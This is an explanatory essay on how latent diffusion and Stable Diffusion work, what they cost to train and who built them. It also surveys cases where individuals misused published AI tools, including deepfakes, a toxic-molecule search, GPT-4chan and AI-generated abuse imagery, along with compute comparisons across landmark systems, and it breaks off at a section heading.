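In December 2021, five researchers, most of them at universities in Munich and Heidelberg, published latent diffusion, a method for generating images with less computation. Stable Diffusion, a model built on this method, followed in August 2022. It came close in quality to the best image generators of the day, and anyone could download it.

### Learning to remove noise

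Researchers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to pictures and teaching a network to predict the noise. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed such models in 2015. In *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) of the University of California, Berkeley, were the first to show that these models could produce high-quality pictures.

Their program can add noise in 1,000 steps, at the end of which almost nothing of the picture remains. It doesn't have to go through them in order, because one formula gives the noisy picture at any step t:

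x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε.

Here x₀ is the original picture and ε is the noise, a random number for every colour value. The value ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. With the team's settings, the program multiplies the picture by 0.95 and the noise by 0.32 at step 100. At step 500 the factors are 0.28 and 0.96, and at step 1,000 the picture's factor is 0.006.

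For each training example, the program picks a picture, a step and some noise at random, mixes them and gives the result to the network along with the step number. The loss is

L = E[‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²],

where ε_θ is the network's prediction of the noise and E is an average over pictures, steps and noise. The double bars with the 2 mean that the program squares the error for each colour value and adds up the squares. Suppose a value in the original is 0.5, the noise is 1 and the step is 500. The noisy value is 0.28 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 1 = 1.10. If the network predicts noise of 0.9, this value adds 0.01 to the loss.

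To generate a picture, the program starts with pure noise and works backwards from step 1,000:

x_{t−1} = (x_t − (1 − α_t) / √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √α_t + σ_t z.

α_t is slightly less than 1, and ᾱ_t is the product of all the α values up to step t. At step 500, the program subtracts only about 1 per cent of the predicted noise. It then rescales the result and adds a little fresh noise, σ_t z. The steps are small because a guess at the finished picture is unreliable while there is still a lot of noise. In the example, a prediction of 0.9 instead of 1 would give an original value of 0.84 instead of 0.5. Large shapes appear early in the process and fine details appear last.

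The loss derived from the model's theory gives some steps more weight than others. Ho and colleagues found that dropping those weights made the pictures much better. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of an image classifier's features for generated and real pictures, with lower scores being better. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the unweighted loss cut the FID from 13.51 to 3.17, slightly better than the 3.26 of the best GAN trained without category labels. On larger pictures of bedrooms, their best score was 4.90, much worse than StyleGAN's 2.65.

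The team used a Google TPU v3-8, which they describe as similar to eight of Nvidia's V100 GPUs. The TensorFlow Research Cloud, which had also lent Connor Leahy his chips, provided it for free. The CIFAR-10 model had 35.7 million parameters and trained in 10.6 hours. At the reported speed, the standard bedroom model would have taken about 12.6 days. Generation was slow because each picture needed 1,000 forward passes, whereas a GAN needs one. A batch of 128 pictures at 256 by 256 pixels took five minutes.

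Researchers have since used diffusion models for other kinds of data. Turner, Diaconu and colleagues (2024) mention protein design, materials design and weather forecasting in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps*.

### Working on compressed pictures

By 2021 the best diffusion models took a lot of computing time to train and run. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that training OpenAI's leading models would take 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100 GPU. Generating the 50,000 pictures needed for a standard test took about five days on an A100, a newer GPU.

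Much of this effort went into details that nobody can see. Ho and colleagues had found that more than half of the information in their model's exact description of a picture concerned imperceptible differences. Rombach and colleagues therefore trained a separate autoencoder network to remove such detail first. Its encoder shrinks the picture to a small grid of numbers, called a latent, and its decoder turns the grid back into a picture. Its training penalises visible differences from the original and uses a discriminator, as a GAN does. The diffusion model then learns to remove noise from the latents. To produce a picture, the program generates a latent step by step and runs the decoder once.

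Stable Diffusion later used a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers each for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. The picture has

512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 values,

and the latent has

64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384,

which is 48 times fewer.

Using latents reduces computation by less than it reduces the amount of data. In one of the team's tests, which involved filling in missing parts of pictures, the latents had one-sixteenth as many values as the pictures, but the time for one pass through the data, including validation, fell only from 21 hours to about 7 to 8. This was partly because the program still had to compress every picture. Quality also improved, with the FID falling from about 25 to between 15 and 16.

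The team also tested how much to compress the pictures. They trained each model on a single A100, with the picture compressed to a grid whose sides were shorter by a factor of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Factors of 1 and 2 made training slow, and a factor of 32 lost too much information. Models with factors from 4 to 16 learned quickly and still produced good pictures.

Both parts had precedents. Some of the same researchers had developed the autoencoder in earlier work, where they used a Transformer to generate the latents. Arash Vahdat and two colleagues had already combined diffusion with an autoencoder, but they trained both networks together, which meant balancing two goals. Rombach and colleagues trained the autoencoder first and kept it fixed while they trained the diffusion model. On a collection of celebrity portraits, their model scored 5.11 and Vahdat's scored 7.22, where lower is better.

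The other major change let text guide the picture. The network that predicts the noise is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks its grid layer by layer and then enlarges it again. Rombach and colleagues added cross-attention to it, using the same formula as the Transformer. The queries come from positions in the picture, and the keys and values come from the words of the prompt. If the prompt is "a red cube beside a blue ball", a position where the cube is taking shape can put most of its weight on "red" and "cube". The same mechanism accepts other instructions, such as labelled boxes showing where each object should go.

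Classifier-free guidance strengthens the effect of the prompt. At each step, the network predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference. If the predictions for some value are 0.4 and 0.2, a guidance strength of 1.5 gives 0.2 + 1.5 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.5. Guidance improved the FID of the team's text-to-image model from 23.31 to 12.63 on a standard set of captioned photographs. OpenAI's GLIDE scored 12.24 but had 6 billion parameters, about four times as many.

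### What the paper reports about hardware

The paper compares training costs in V100-days, counting one day on an A100 as 2.2 days on a V100:

| Pictures | Model | V100-days | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churches | StyleGAN2 | 64 | 3.86 |
| Churches | Latent diffusion | 18 | 4.02 |
| Bedrooms | ADM (OpenAI) | 232 | 1.90 |
| Bedrooms | Latent diffusion | 55–60 | 2.95 |
| ImageNet | BigGAN-deep | 128–256 | 6.95 |
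| ImageNet | ADM, guided | 962 | 4.59 |
| ImageNet | ADM, guided, with upsampling | 349 | 3.85 |
| ImageNet | Latent diffusion, guided | 271 | 3.60 |

On images of churches and bedrooms, latent diffusion used about three-quarters less compute but scored slightly worse. On ImageNet it had the best score and needed far less compute than one guided version of ADM. The saving was much smaller against another version of ADM, which generated a small image and then enlarged it. Including another 29 V100-days for the autoencoder, latent diffusion took 300 V100-days, 14 per cent less than that version.

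According to the paper, every diffusion model trained on a single A100 except one, which used eight V100s. A single A100 is plausible for the church model, which would have taken about eight days. The ImageNet model would have needed about four months on one A100, but the team retrained it for a revised version of the paper that appeared less than four months after the first. They probably used several cards for the later models and left the old description in place. Even so, the hardware was within reach of a university group. The German economics ministry and the German Research Foundation supported the work.

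### From the method to Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion needed much more hardware, and Emad Mostaque's London start-up, Stability AI, paid for the GPUs. The project's documentation on Hugging Face describes an autoencoder that shortens each side of the picture by a factor of 8, a U-Net with 860 million parameters, and a ready-made text encoder from OpenAI.

According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the model first trained for 237,000 steps on pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, then for 194,000 steps at 512 by 512. With 2,048 pictures per step, the first stage used about 490 million pictures, only a fifth of the collection available. Later versions trained further on pictures that a program rated as likely to appeal to people.

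Stability AI's *stable-diffusion*, another copy of the model's documentation, gives a total of 150,000 hours on A100 GPUs rented from Amazon. Mostaque gave the same number on Twitter. The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000* reports that he also said the cluster had 256 GPUs and the market price was about $600,000. That works out to $4 per GPU-hour and a little over 24 days on the full cluster. But Clark (2023), in *Import AI 328*, cites Mostaque for a price of about $300,000. The two prices may differ only in the hourly rate, since 150,000 hours at $2 each would cost $300,000. Both leave out salaries and the cost of the borrowed data and text encoder.

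An A100 has a peak rate of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 30 per cent of that rate, the training compute was

150,000 × 3,600 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 5.1 × 10²² FLOP.

Training Stable Diffusion took about as much GPU time as training GPT-NeoX-20B, which used about 176,000 A100 hours. Few university groups could have obtained 256 A100s for a month in 2022, though a wealthy individual could have rented them.

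Stability AI later struggled to pay for its computing. GPU costs had left the company with only $4 million by October 2023, according to a web-forum bot's (AutoTL;DR) summary of a press investigation, though a bot's summary is weak evidence for the exact sum.

The finished model could run on a graphics card with 10 gigabytes of memory. Its licence prohibited harmful uses, but the developers had no way to stop people who ignored it, and some used the model to make abusive images.

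### The volunteers' pictures and OpenAI's text encoder

Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to captioned pictures on the web. LAION is a non-profit organisation that began as a group of volunteers around Christoph Schuhmann, a German schoolteacher. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) has 16 authors, some from universities, EleutherAI or Stability AI. The group had already published LAION-400M, with about 400 million captioned pictures. The largest public collection by anyone else had about 100 million, and its text sometimes had little to do with the image.

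The volunteers began with Common Crawl, the archive of web pages that EleutherAI had also used. Many web pages include a short description of each picture for people who can't see it, and the volunteers used these descriptions as captions. They downloaded the pictures with about 300 rented computers, each with 1 gigabyte of memory. One computer could process 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes, so 50 billion links would have taken all the computers together four to six months.

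Most captions were useless, so the volunteers used CLIP, which OpenAI had released in 2021, to find the good ones automatically. CLIP has two networks, one for pictures and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned pictures so that a picture and its own caption would get similar lists. Schuhmann and colleagues measured the similarity on a scale where 1 means the lists point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. They discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28 and pairs in other languages that scored below 0.26. This removed about 90 per cent of the original 50 billion pictures.

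Stable Diffusion also used CLIP's text encoder and left its parameters unchanged, whereas the 2021 latent diffusion model had trained its own text encoder from scratch. Stable Diffusion therefore depended on OpenAI's work both to choose its training pictures and to interpret its prompts. OpenAI had published CLIP's weights but not the 400 million pictures used to train it.

LAION soon reduced that dependence. Using a supercomputer at Jülich in Germany, its members trained their own versions of CLIP on public data and came close to OpenAI's results. Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022, used the text encoder from one of these versions.

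Schuhmann and colleagues recommended LAION-5B, in its form at the time, only for academic research, and advised against using it in finished products without careful study of the resulting models. Their paper appeared in October 2022, two months after the release of Stable Diffusion, which it listed among the dataset's successes.

### Who made Stable Diffusion

The Decoder calls Stability AI "the driving force" behind Stable Diffusion. *Stable Diffusion v1 Model Card* lists Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser, two of the five latent diffusion researchers, as the model's developers and does not list a company among them. Esser worked at Runway, a New York video software company, and Rombach was at the university in Munich.

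The disagreement became public in October 2022, when Runway released version 1.5. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take the model down, calling it a leak of Stability AI's intellectual property. Runway replied that Esser and Rombach had developed the model, that its licence allowed the release, and that Stability AI had donated the computing power. Stability AI then withdrew its request.

News reports still divide the credit for Stable Diffusion differently. In *Ukryli se v temném lese a vybudovali AI startup s miliardovou cenovkou*, CzechCrunch reports that Rombach, Esser and Andreas Blattmann made it for Stability AI, whereas Sifted credits Rombach and his colleagues without mentioning the company's part. The evidence supports the researchers' claim to the design, which they had published eight months before the release. Stability AI's claim rests mainly on having supplied the GPUs, without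 which the researchers had trained nothing comparable.

### DALL-E 2 and Imagen

OpenAI announced DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and Google announced Imagen in May. Both were diffusion models that generated a small picture and then enlarged it.

| | DALL-E 2 | Imagen | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of the main paper | 5 | 14 | 5 (latent diffusion) |
| Announcement or release | April 2022 | May 2022 | August 2022 |
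| Training compute | About 1 million A100-hours (Mostaque's guess) | 256 TPU v4 chips for the base model | 150,000 A100-hours |
| Access in August 2022 | Invited users, through OpenAI's website | None for the public | Anyone could download the weights |

Researchers at OpenAI and Google could also use their employers' data, engineers and computers. Mostaque's figure for DALL-E 2's compute is a competitor's guess, and OpenAI has not published a figure. If Mostaque is right, Stable Diffusion took about 15 per cent as much compute as DALL-E 2.

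Imagen was probably the strongest of the three at following prompts. Its FID on the standard photographs was 7.27, compared with 12.63 for the earlier latent diffusion model. Jonathan Ho, who had moved to Google, co-wrote the paper. Google's team also trained Imagen partly on LAION-400M.

Rombach and colleagues published the method behind Stable Diffusion months before DALL-E 2 appeared, so Stable Diffusion was not simply a copy of OpenAI's or Google's model. But by the time it was being trained on Stability AI's GPUs, both companies had shown how good generated pictures could be. The released weights let outsiders retrain Stable Diffusion on their own pictures and change any part of it, which neither OpenAI nor Google offered with its model.

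### How the price fell

The start-up MosaicML trained a similar model from scratch for $160,000 a few months after Stable Diffusion's release, and by the spring of 2023 it had cut the cost to under $50,000. At MosaicML's price of $2 per A100-hour, $50,000 buys 25,000 hours, so the training took at most a sixth of the hours used for Stable Diffusion. The rest of the drop from Stable Diffusion's $600,000 comes from the lower hourly price.

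One of MosaicML's largest savings came from running the autoencoder and text encoder only once for each picture and caption, according to Databricks, which later bought the company. Neither component changes during training, so their output for a given picture and caption is always the same, but ordinary training recomputes it each time the picture comes up. MosaicML stored the results and then trained only the U-Net. It also used less precise numbers for some of the calculations. Computing the latents in advance took 3,784 A100-hours and cost $7,600, according to the project's instructions on Ecosyste.ms.

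Researchers working with Sony's AI laboratory cut the cost of training much further. *Stretching Each Dollar* describes a model with 1.16 billion parameters that cost $1,890 to train on 37 million images and reached an FID of 12.7. The paper reports that this is 118 times less than the cost of Stable Diffusion, which implies that Stable Diffusion cost about $223,000, or $1.50 per GPU-hour. With Mostaque's figure of $600,000, the ratio would be more than 300.

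In the supplement to *Stretching Each Dollar* (2025), the researchers explain that the $1,890 excludes the cost of compressing the pictures and encoding the captions, because other training runs could reuse the results. They took their autoencoder from Stable Diffusion XL, a later model from Stability AI. Some of their training pictures came from other image generators, which others had already paid to train. Training runs have clearly become much cheaper, but all of these projects started with expensive parts made by others.

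### Black Forest Labs

Rombach left Stability AI in early 2024 and, according to CzechCrunch, persuaded about a dozen colleagues to join him. He founded Black Forest Labs in Freiburg with Blattmann and Esser. Dominik Lorenz, another of the five latent diffusion researchers, joined them. Björn Ommer, who had led the university group, stayed in Munich. The company launched in August 2024 with $31 million from investors and an image generator called FLUX.1.

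Black Forest Labs is no longer a small team. Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026) reports a staff of 100 and more than $450 million in investment. A funding round in December 2025 valued the company at $3.25 billion. Adobe, Canva, Meta and Microsoft build on its models.

In July, Black Forest Labs (2026) announced FLUX 3, which learns from images, video and sound together. The company says the model can be extended to predict a robot's actions. In October it released downloadable weights for FLUX 3 Image Klein, a version that can run on a consumer graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026), published in December, advertises paid business licences to FLUX weights and a model that generates a picture in three seconds.

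## Harmful systems that individuals built with these advances

Some people also used published methods and weights to do harm, and a few used them to show that harm was possible. In four well-known cases from before 2023, one person or a handful of people started from existing software, data or models. GPT-4chan was built from GPT-J, and a wave of abusive images was made with Stable Diffusion. Face-swapped pornography and a computer search for toxic molecules relied on more general neural-network tools.

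### The Reddit user who gave deepfakes their name

In late 2017 an anonymous Reddit user named "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos in which his program had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. Timothy Anderson of Stanford University dates the forum for these videos to 2 November. A video with Gal Gadot's face followed in December. Vice's *“Deepfake” videos like that Gal Gadot porn are only getting more convincing* called it reasonably convincing, except that the eyes didn't blink.

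The user said he had developed the program with open-source software, according to DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn*. Nextgov's *Google Gave the World Powerful AI Tools, and the World Made Porn* (2018) blames the free release of tools such as TensorFlow, the Google library that the Transformer team's code also ran on. Companies and academics had therefore done most of the underlying work, and the user added a working program for one use and an audience for the results. It is unclear how long the program took him to write.

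The videos spread quickly after a second Reddit user posted FakeApp, a program that made them far easier to create, in early January 2018. The forum eventually had 91,000 subscribers, and its members soon moved on from celebrities. According to Vice's *The Toxic Online Culture of AI-Assisted Porn*, they shared videos of girlfriends from their school days and other private individuals who did not know that anyone had used their faces.

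Reddit closed the forum in February 2018, about three months after it opened, and Twitter and other sites also banned the videos. But many stayed online, and Vice found no serious consequences for the people who made them. The women in the videos had not agreed to appear in pornography, and a classmate or employer who came across a video might not know it was fake. Some Reddit users still objected to the ban, arguing that an obvious fake hurts nobody.

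Legislation took much longer. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required websites to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

### The drug company's list of toxic molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, uses neural networks to look for treatments for rare diseases. The organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological threats invited it to speak about how someone might misuse such software. Its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, had never considered the question. They decided to test whether MegaSyn, the company's program for generating potential drugs, would also generate poisons.

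Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the program generated 40,000 molecules in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac. The molecules included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules, some of which the software predicted to be more toxic than VX. Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors published the result in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022.

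The six hours and the old computer that news reports emphasised describe only the final run. The company had already built MegaSyn and spent a lot of time modelling which molecules are toxic, and its researchers had decades of experience in the field. A beginner with the same Mac would have had none of this. The team also used data that other scientists had made public.

King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), an announcement from co-author Filippa Lentzos's university, describes all 40,000 molecules as highly toxic. But nobody made or tested any of them, so their toxicity is only a prediction. Urbina told Chemistry World that some of the predictions were bound to be wrong, although he thought there was a real possibility that the list contained something more potent than VX. He reasonably took the known weapons on the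 list as a sign that the search was in the right area, but their presence is weaker evidence about molecules that no chemist has studied.

The researchers chose to stop there, without intervention from the law or any outside body. They worried that they might have crossed an ethical line just by running the program, and they decided not to narrow down the list by computer or test anything on it.

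In their paper they called the experience a wake-up call for their field and warned that companies that make chemicals to order faced few checks. They recommended better ethical training for science and computing students, and a hotline for reporting anyone developing toxic molecules for harmful purposes. They also suggested giving people access to such models over the internet while releasing code and data only on request. OpenAI had made a similar choice with GPT-3. Shahar Avin, who studies risk at the University of Cambridge, was less surprised by the result than by how much it shocked drug researchers. He argued that anyone with a large set of toxicity data should have thought of this test already.

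Other experts replied that proposing a molecule is very different from making a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons at George Mason University, noted that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to do in practice what seemed possible in theory. She thought it premature to regulate the software before anyone had shown that it helped with an actual weapon. The chemist Derek Lowe, quoted in The Japan Times' *Confronting AI's potential to create new chemical weapons* (2022), instead doubted that anyone who wanted to cause havoc would need a new compound, because the known nerve agents are deadly enough. Jeffrey Kovac, a chemist at the University of Tennessee, likewise doubted that more toxic compounds would make much difference.

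These replies are convincing about a lone individual, who would gain little from a list of untested molecules, but less so about a government that already has chemists and laboratories. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought such lists could still speed up weapons development.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's reply also depends on practical work staying difficult. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons conclude that people could misuse AI tools to design toxic chemicals with less expertise and in less time. They add that automated laboratories may reduce the need for hands-on skill, although these are still mostly found in advanced research settings.

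### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher and YouTuber, announced in May 2022 that he would build a language model that wrote like the users of /pol/, a board on the web forum 4chan known for racist and extremist posts. He started with GPT-J, EleutherAI's open model, and trained it further on millions of posts from the board that academic researchers had already collected and published. He released GPT-4chan on 3 June, so the project took him about a month at most. EleutherAI had already done the much larger job of training GPT-J, which he could use for free.

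Kilcher then let the model post on /pol/ without supervision. He didn't tell the board's users that they were arguing with a program, and most of them didn't notice. He also put the weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download. He said he wanted to see how the model would perform on a hostile forum and to start a discussion about what language models can do.

The documented harm is small compared with that of deepfakes. The model added offensive posts to a board already full of them, and it is hard to identify a particular victim. Critics were more concerned about the example he had set by experimenting on people without their knowledge and then giving the model away. More than 300 people signed a petition condemning what he had done.

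Hugging Face first restricted access to the model and then blocked downloads, after its chief executive, Clément Delangue, joined the public discussion on the model's page. This closed the main source of copies but didn't affect copies people already had. GPT-J and the collection of posts also remained public.

### Abusive images made with altered copies of Stable Diffusion

Altered copies of Stable Diffusion did much more serious harm. By 2023, the year after the model's release, offenders were using open image generators to produce child sexual abuse material, according to *Generative ML and CSAM*, a joint report by the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child-protection charity Thorn. The offenders were anonymous, and most had no part in developing the technology. They only had to adapt the finished model or find a copy that someone else had adapted.

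In a case study that Partnership on AI (2024) published in November, Thorn reported that altered versions of the two-year-old Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still the most popular tool in dark-web communities devoted to child abuse, even though newer image generators were available. Stability AI had briefly tried to have version 1.5 taken down, but its objection concerned ownership rather than abuse.

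The model's training data contained abusive images too. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory announced that it had found more than 1,000 verified images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5 (Hendrix, 2023, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*). The verified images made up about one in six million of the dataset's links, and it is uncertain how much they contributed to what the model could produce. They harmed the children in them regardless, because every copy is a further violation.

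David Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, said in PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos* that a dataset taken from the whole internet should have stayed within a research operation, if anyone made one at all. He thought nobody should have released it openly without much more careful checks. The LAION volunteers had advised against using the dataset in finished products, but they could not enforce that advice.

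The most detailed recent figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed. Its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos that the charity's analysts assessed in 2025. That was 14 per cent more than in 2024, according to Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*. Of the 3,443 videos, 65 per cent fell into the most severe category under UK law, compared with 43 per cent of videos made without AI.

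Reports to the charity grew much faster than the number of images. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives 491 confirmed reports in 2025, up from 193 the year before. The report and image counts measure different things, since a single report can lead to one image or to hundreds. Both depend on how hard people look, so neither shows how much of this material exists. They also don't show how much came from Stable Diffusion, because many other image and video generators were available by 2025.

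Nothing has stopped this use of the model. The licence doesn't deter people who are already committing a serious crime, and nobody can recall the weights. Stopping it depends on the police, the websites that host the images and the law. The Internet Watch Foundation called on the European Union to criminalise AI-generated abuse material in all its forms (*Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse*, 2026). The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments to the EU's AI rules would ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December.

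### Adaptation or a new capability

All four cases adapted existing work. The Reddit user, Kilcher and the people who altered Stable Diffusion put other people's work to a new use, while the drug company repurposed finished software it had written itself, and its result remained a list of predictions. None of them trained a large model from scratch or discovered a method that other researchers went on to use.

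The amount of harm had little to do with the skill of the people involved. The chemists had the most expertise and harmed nobody, partly because they chose to stop and partly because a molecule designed on a computer can't hurt anyone until someone makes it in a laboratory. A pornographic video or an abusive image does its damage as soon as someone shares it. The deepfake forum and the altered copies of Stable Diffusion did the most harm because they gave thousands of people a usable tool.

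Adapting existing technology can still give people an ability they did not have before. Before 2017, film studios could put one person's face on another's body, but a teenager with a grudge against a classmate had no way to do it. The program that changed this contained no new science, but the harm to the classmate is the same. This could also happen with a more dangerous technology if someone turned an expert's tool into something anybody could use.

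Kilcher and the drug company publicised their own work, and the Reddit user wanted an audience. A person who built something dangerous in secret would appear in a list like this only if the attempt caused visible damage or the police discovered it. The four cases are good evidence that individuals can do serious harm by adapting published models, but someone could also have created a new dangerous capability and kept quiet about it.

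## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares six systems from the five cases. Each compute figure covers one final training run.

| Case | Year | Core people | Chips and time | Training compute (FLOP) | Large project of the same period | Borrowed inputs | Kind of achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 3 | 2 GTX 580s, 5–6 days | 5 × 10¹⁷ | Google's network on 16,000 processor cores, 3 days | ImageNet, CUDA, an old network design | Demonstration |
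| GANs | 2014 | 8 | Not published | Unknown | Google's translation network on 8 GPUs | Datasets, Theano, public computers | New idea |
| Transformer (big) | 2017 | 8 | 8 P100s, 3.5 days | 1–2 × 10¹⁹ | AlphaGo Zero, about 2 × 10²³ FLOP | Translation data, attention, Google's chips and software | New idea and demonstration |
| Latent diffusion (ImageNet model) | 2021 | 5 | About 123 A100-days | 1 × 10²¹ | Microsoft and Nvidia's language model with 530 billion parameters | Earlier diffusion methods, public datasets | New idea |
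| GPT-NeoX-20B | 2022 | 5 built the training system | 96 A100s, 76 days | 6 × 10²² | The same Microsoft and Nvidia model | CoreWeave's GPUs, GPT-3's published settings | Replication and open release |
| Stable Diffusion | 2022 | 2 listed developers | 256 A100s, about 24 days | 5 × 10²² | DALL-E 2, about 1 million A100-hours (a rival's guess) | Stability AI's GPUs, LAION-5B, OpenAI's text encoder | Open release |

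AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google's DeepMind, used more compute than any other published system of 2017. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim et al., 2022) cites an estimate that GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much, which puts AlphaGo Zero at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The other large projects are well-known examples from the same period, and companies may have trained bigger systems without publishing them.

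The compute figures are rough. OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* puts AlexNet at about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, just over half of OpenAI's earlier figure, possibly because the newer estimate counts a multiply-add as one operation. In Epoch AI's *AI Models*, the public database that grew out of Sevilla and colleagues' work, even entries labelled "confident" may be off by a factor of three.

### Compute compared with other systems of the time

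Training GPT-NeoX-20B took more than 100,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet, but compute use had grown across the whole field in between. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a trend line to 72 notable systems, excluding exceptionally large ones, and found that compute doubled about every six months from AlexNet to early 2022. AlexNet used roughly twelve times the compute the line gives for its date, the big Transformer between a quarter and a half, and GPT-NeoX-20B about three times. AlexNet therefore used the least compute of the three, but the most relative to the trend at the time. These ratios are approximate because the line fits loosely and there are few systems near its start.

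The Transformer used the least compute relative to the largest projects. AlphaGo Zero, which was built to play Go, used 10,000 to 20,000 times as much. But for English-to-German translation, the big Transformer used about as much compute as Google's previous network. GPT-NeoX-20B used 18 per cent of GPT-3's compute, and Stable Diffusion may have used about 15 per cent of DALL-E 2's. Each team needed enough hardware to compete on its own task, regardless of how much the largest projects had.

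A short author list doesn't necessarily mean that a team used little hardware. Le and seven colleagues, a team the same size as the Transformer paper's, trained Google's network on 16,000 processor cores.

### Four patterns and their exceptions

Most of the people involved had years of practice. Krizhevsky was already skilled at GPU programming, Goodfellow had just handed in his doctoral thesis, and Shazeer had joined Google in 2000. EleutherAI is the main exception, since most of its early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields. The students who copied GPT-2 had no experience with language models either, but both groups were following published methods. Experience probably matters most when an untested method fails and somebody has to work out whether the idea or the settings are at fault.

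Every team also depended on larger institutions for data, software or chips. Teams came closest to independence with data, since volunteers assembled both the Pile and LAION-5B, but they relied on Common Crawl, and LAION's members sorted their pictures with OpenAI's CLIP. No team found a similar way to pool GPUs. Volunteers can gather text or links in small pieces over many months, whereas a large training run needs many fast, closely connected chips at the same time.

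Public tests made several of the results easy to check. Anyone could count AlexNet's errors, compare translation scores or run GPT-NeoX-20B on the tests that OpenAI had used. GANs had no reliable test, and substantial follow-up work took about a year to appear. Even with a public test, a good score speeds up acceptance only if sceptics respect the test. DanNet won four contests in 2011 and 2012 but changed few minds in computer vision.

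Others could often copy a published result within months. Two students released their version of GPT-2 half a year after OpenAI announced the original, and MosaicML trained a model similar to Stable Diffusion even sooner. A downloadable model of GPT-3's size took two years, because others knew the method from OpenAI's paper but lacked the machines to train it.

### AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2

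Several of the decade's landmarks came from large teams. The main paper on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, has 20 authors. The GPT-3 paper has 31, and the paper on AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, has 34.

Sevilla and colleagues identify a separate class of very large systems, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015. These systems used about a hundred times as much compute as expected from the existing trend, which the researchers attribute to companies' larger budgets. They cite cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3, but warn that nobody outside the companies knows the true amounts. GPT-3 used more compute than AlphaGo Zero, so its lower estimate must reflect cheaper computing, different assumptions or both. The researchers acknowledge that they first drew the line between ordinary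 and very large systems by eye.

AlphaFold 2 depended more on a large team than on vast computing power. It trained for about eleven days on 128 TPU v3 cores, half as many as GPT-J used. A university group might have obtained that much computing power, but would have struggled to assemble so many full-time specialists in both machine learning and protein structure.

All three projects also used methods that smaller groups had developed. AlphaGo used convolutional networks, GPT-3 used the Transformer architecture, and AlphaFold 2 used attention.

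### How common small-team landmarks were

Most machine-learning research came from small teams, so it is not surprising that small teams produced landmarks. *Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the average AI paper had about two authors in 2000 and about four in the later years of its data, which end in 2019. *A Comprehensive Study of Groundbreaking Machine Learning Research* (2023) reports that in the journals with the most highly cited machine-learning articles, those articles averaged about three to five authors.

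These averages give a rough estimate of how many notable systems had few authors and unexceptional compute. Sevilla and colleagues class 72 of the 91 systems they analysed from 2012 to early 2022, or 79 per cent, as regular in scale. They do not report author numbers, but if papers average four authors and each has at least one, at most 30 per cent can have eleven or more. So out of 100 notable systems, between 49 and 79 would have had ten or fewer authors and a regular amount of compute.

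This estimate assumes that papers on notable systems have no more authors than the average AI paper, which may be wrong. "Regular" is also relative to the date. By early 2022 the trend line had reached 2 × 10²² FLOP, which would have taken a server with eight A100s about ten months. The share of systems that a university group could have trained is therefore lower.

The choice of systems matters too. Sevilla and colleagues left out a handful with unusually little compute, and they say a larger sample would contain more low-budget work. The current database leans further towards expensive projects, because Epoch AI now counts a system as notable if it cost more than $1 million to develop, even if hardly anyone used or cited it.

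### Failed teams, failed runs and forgotten names

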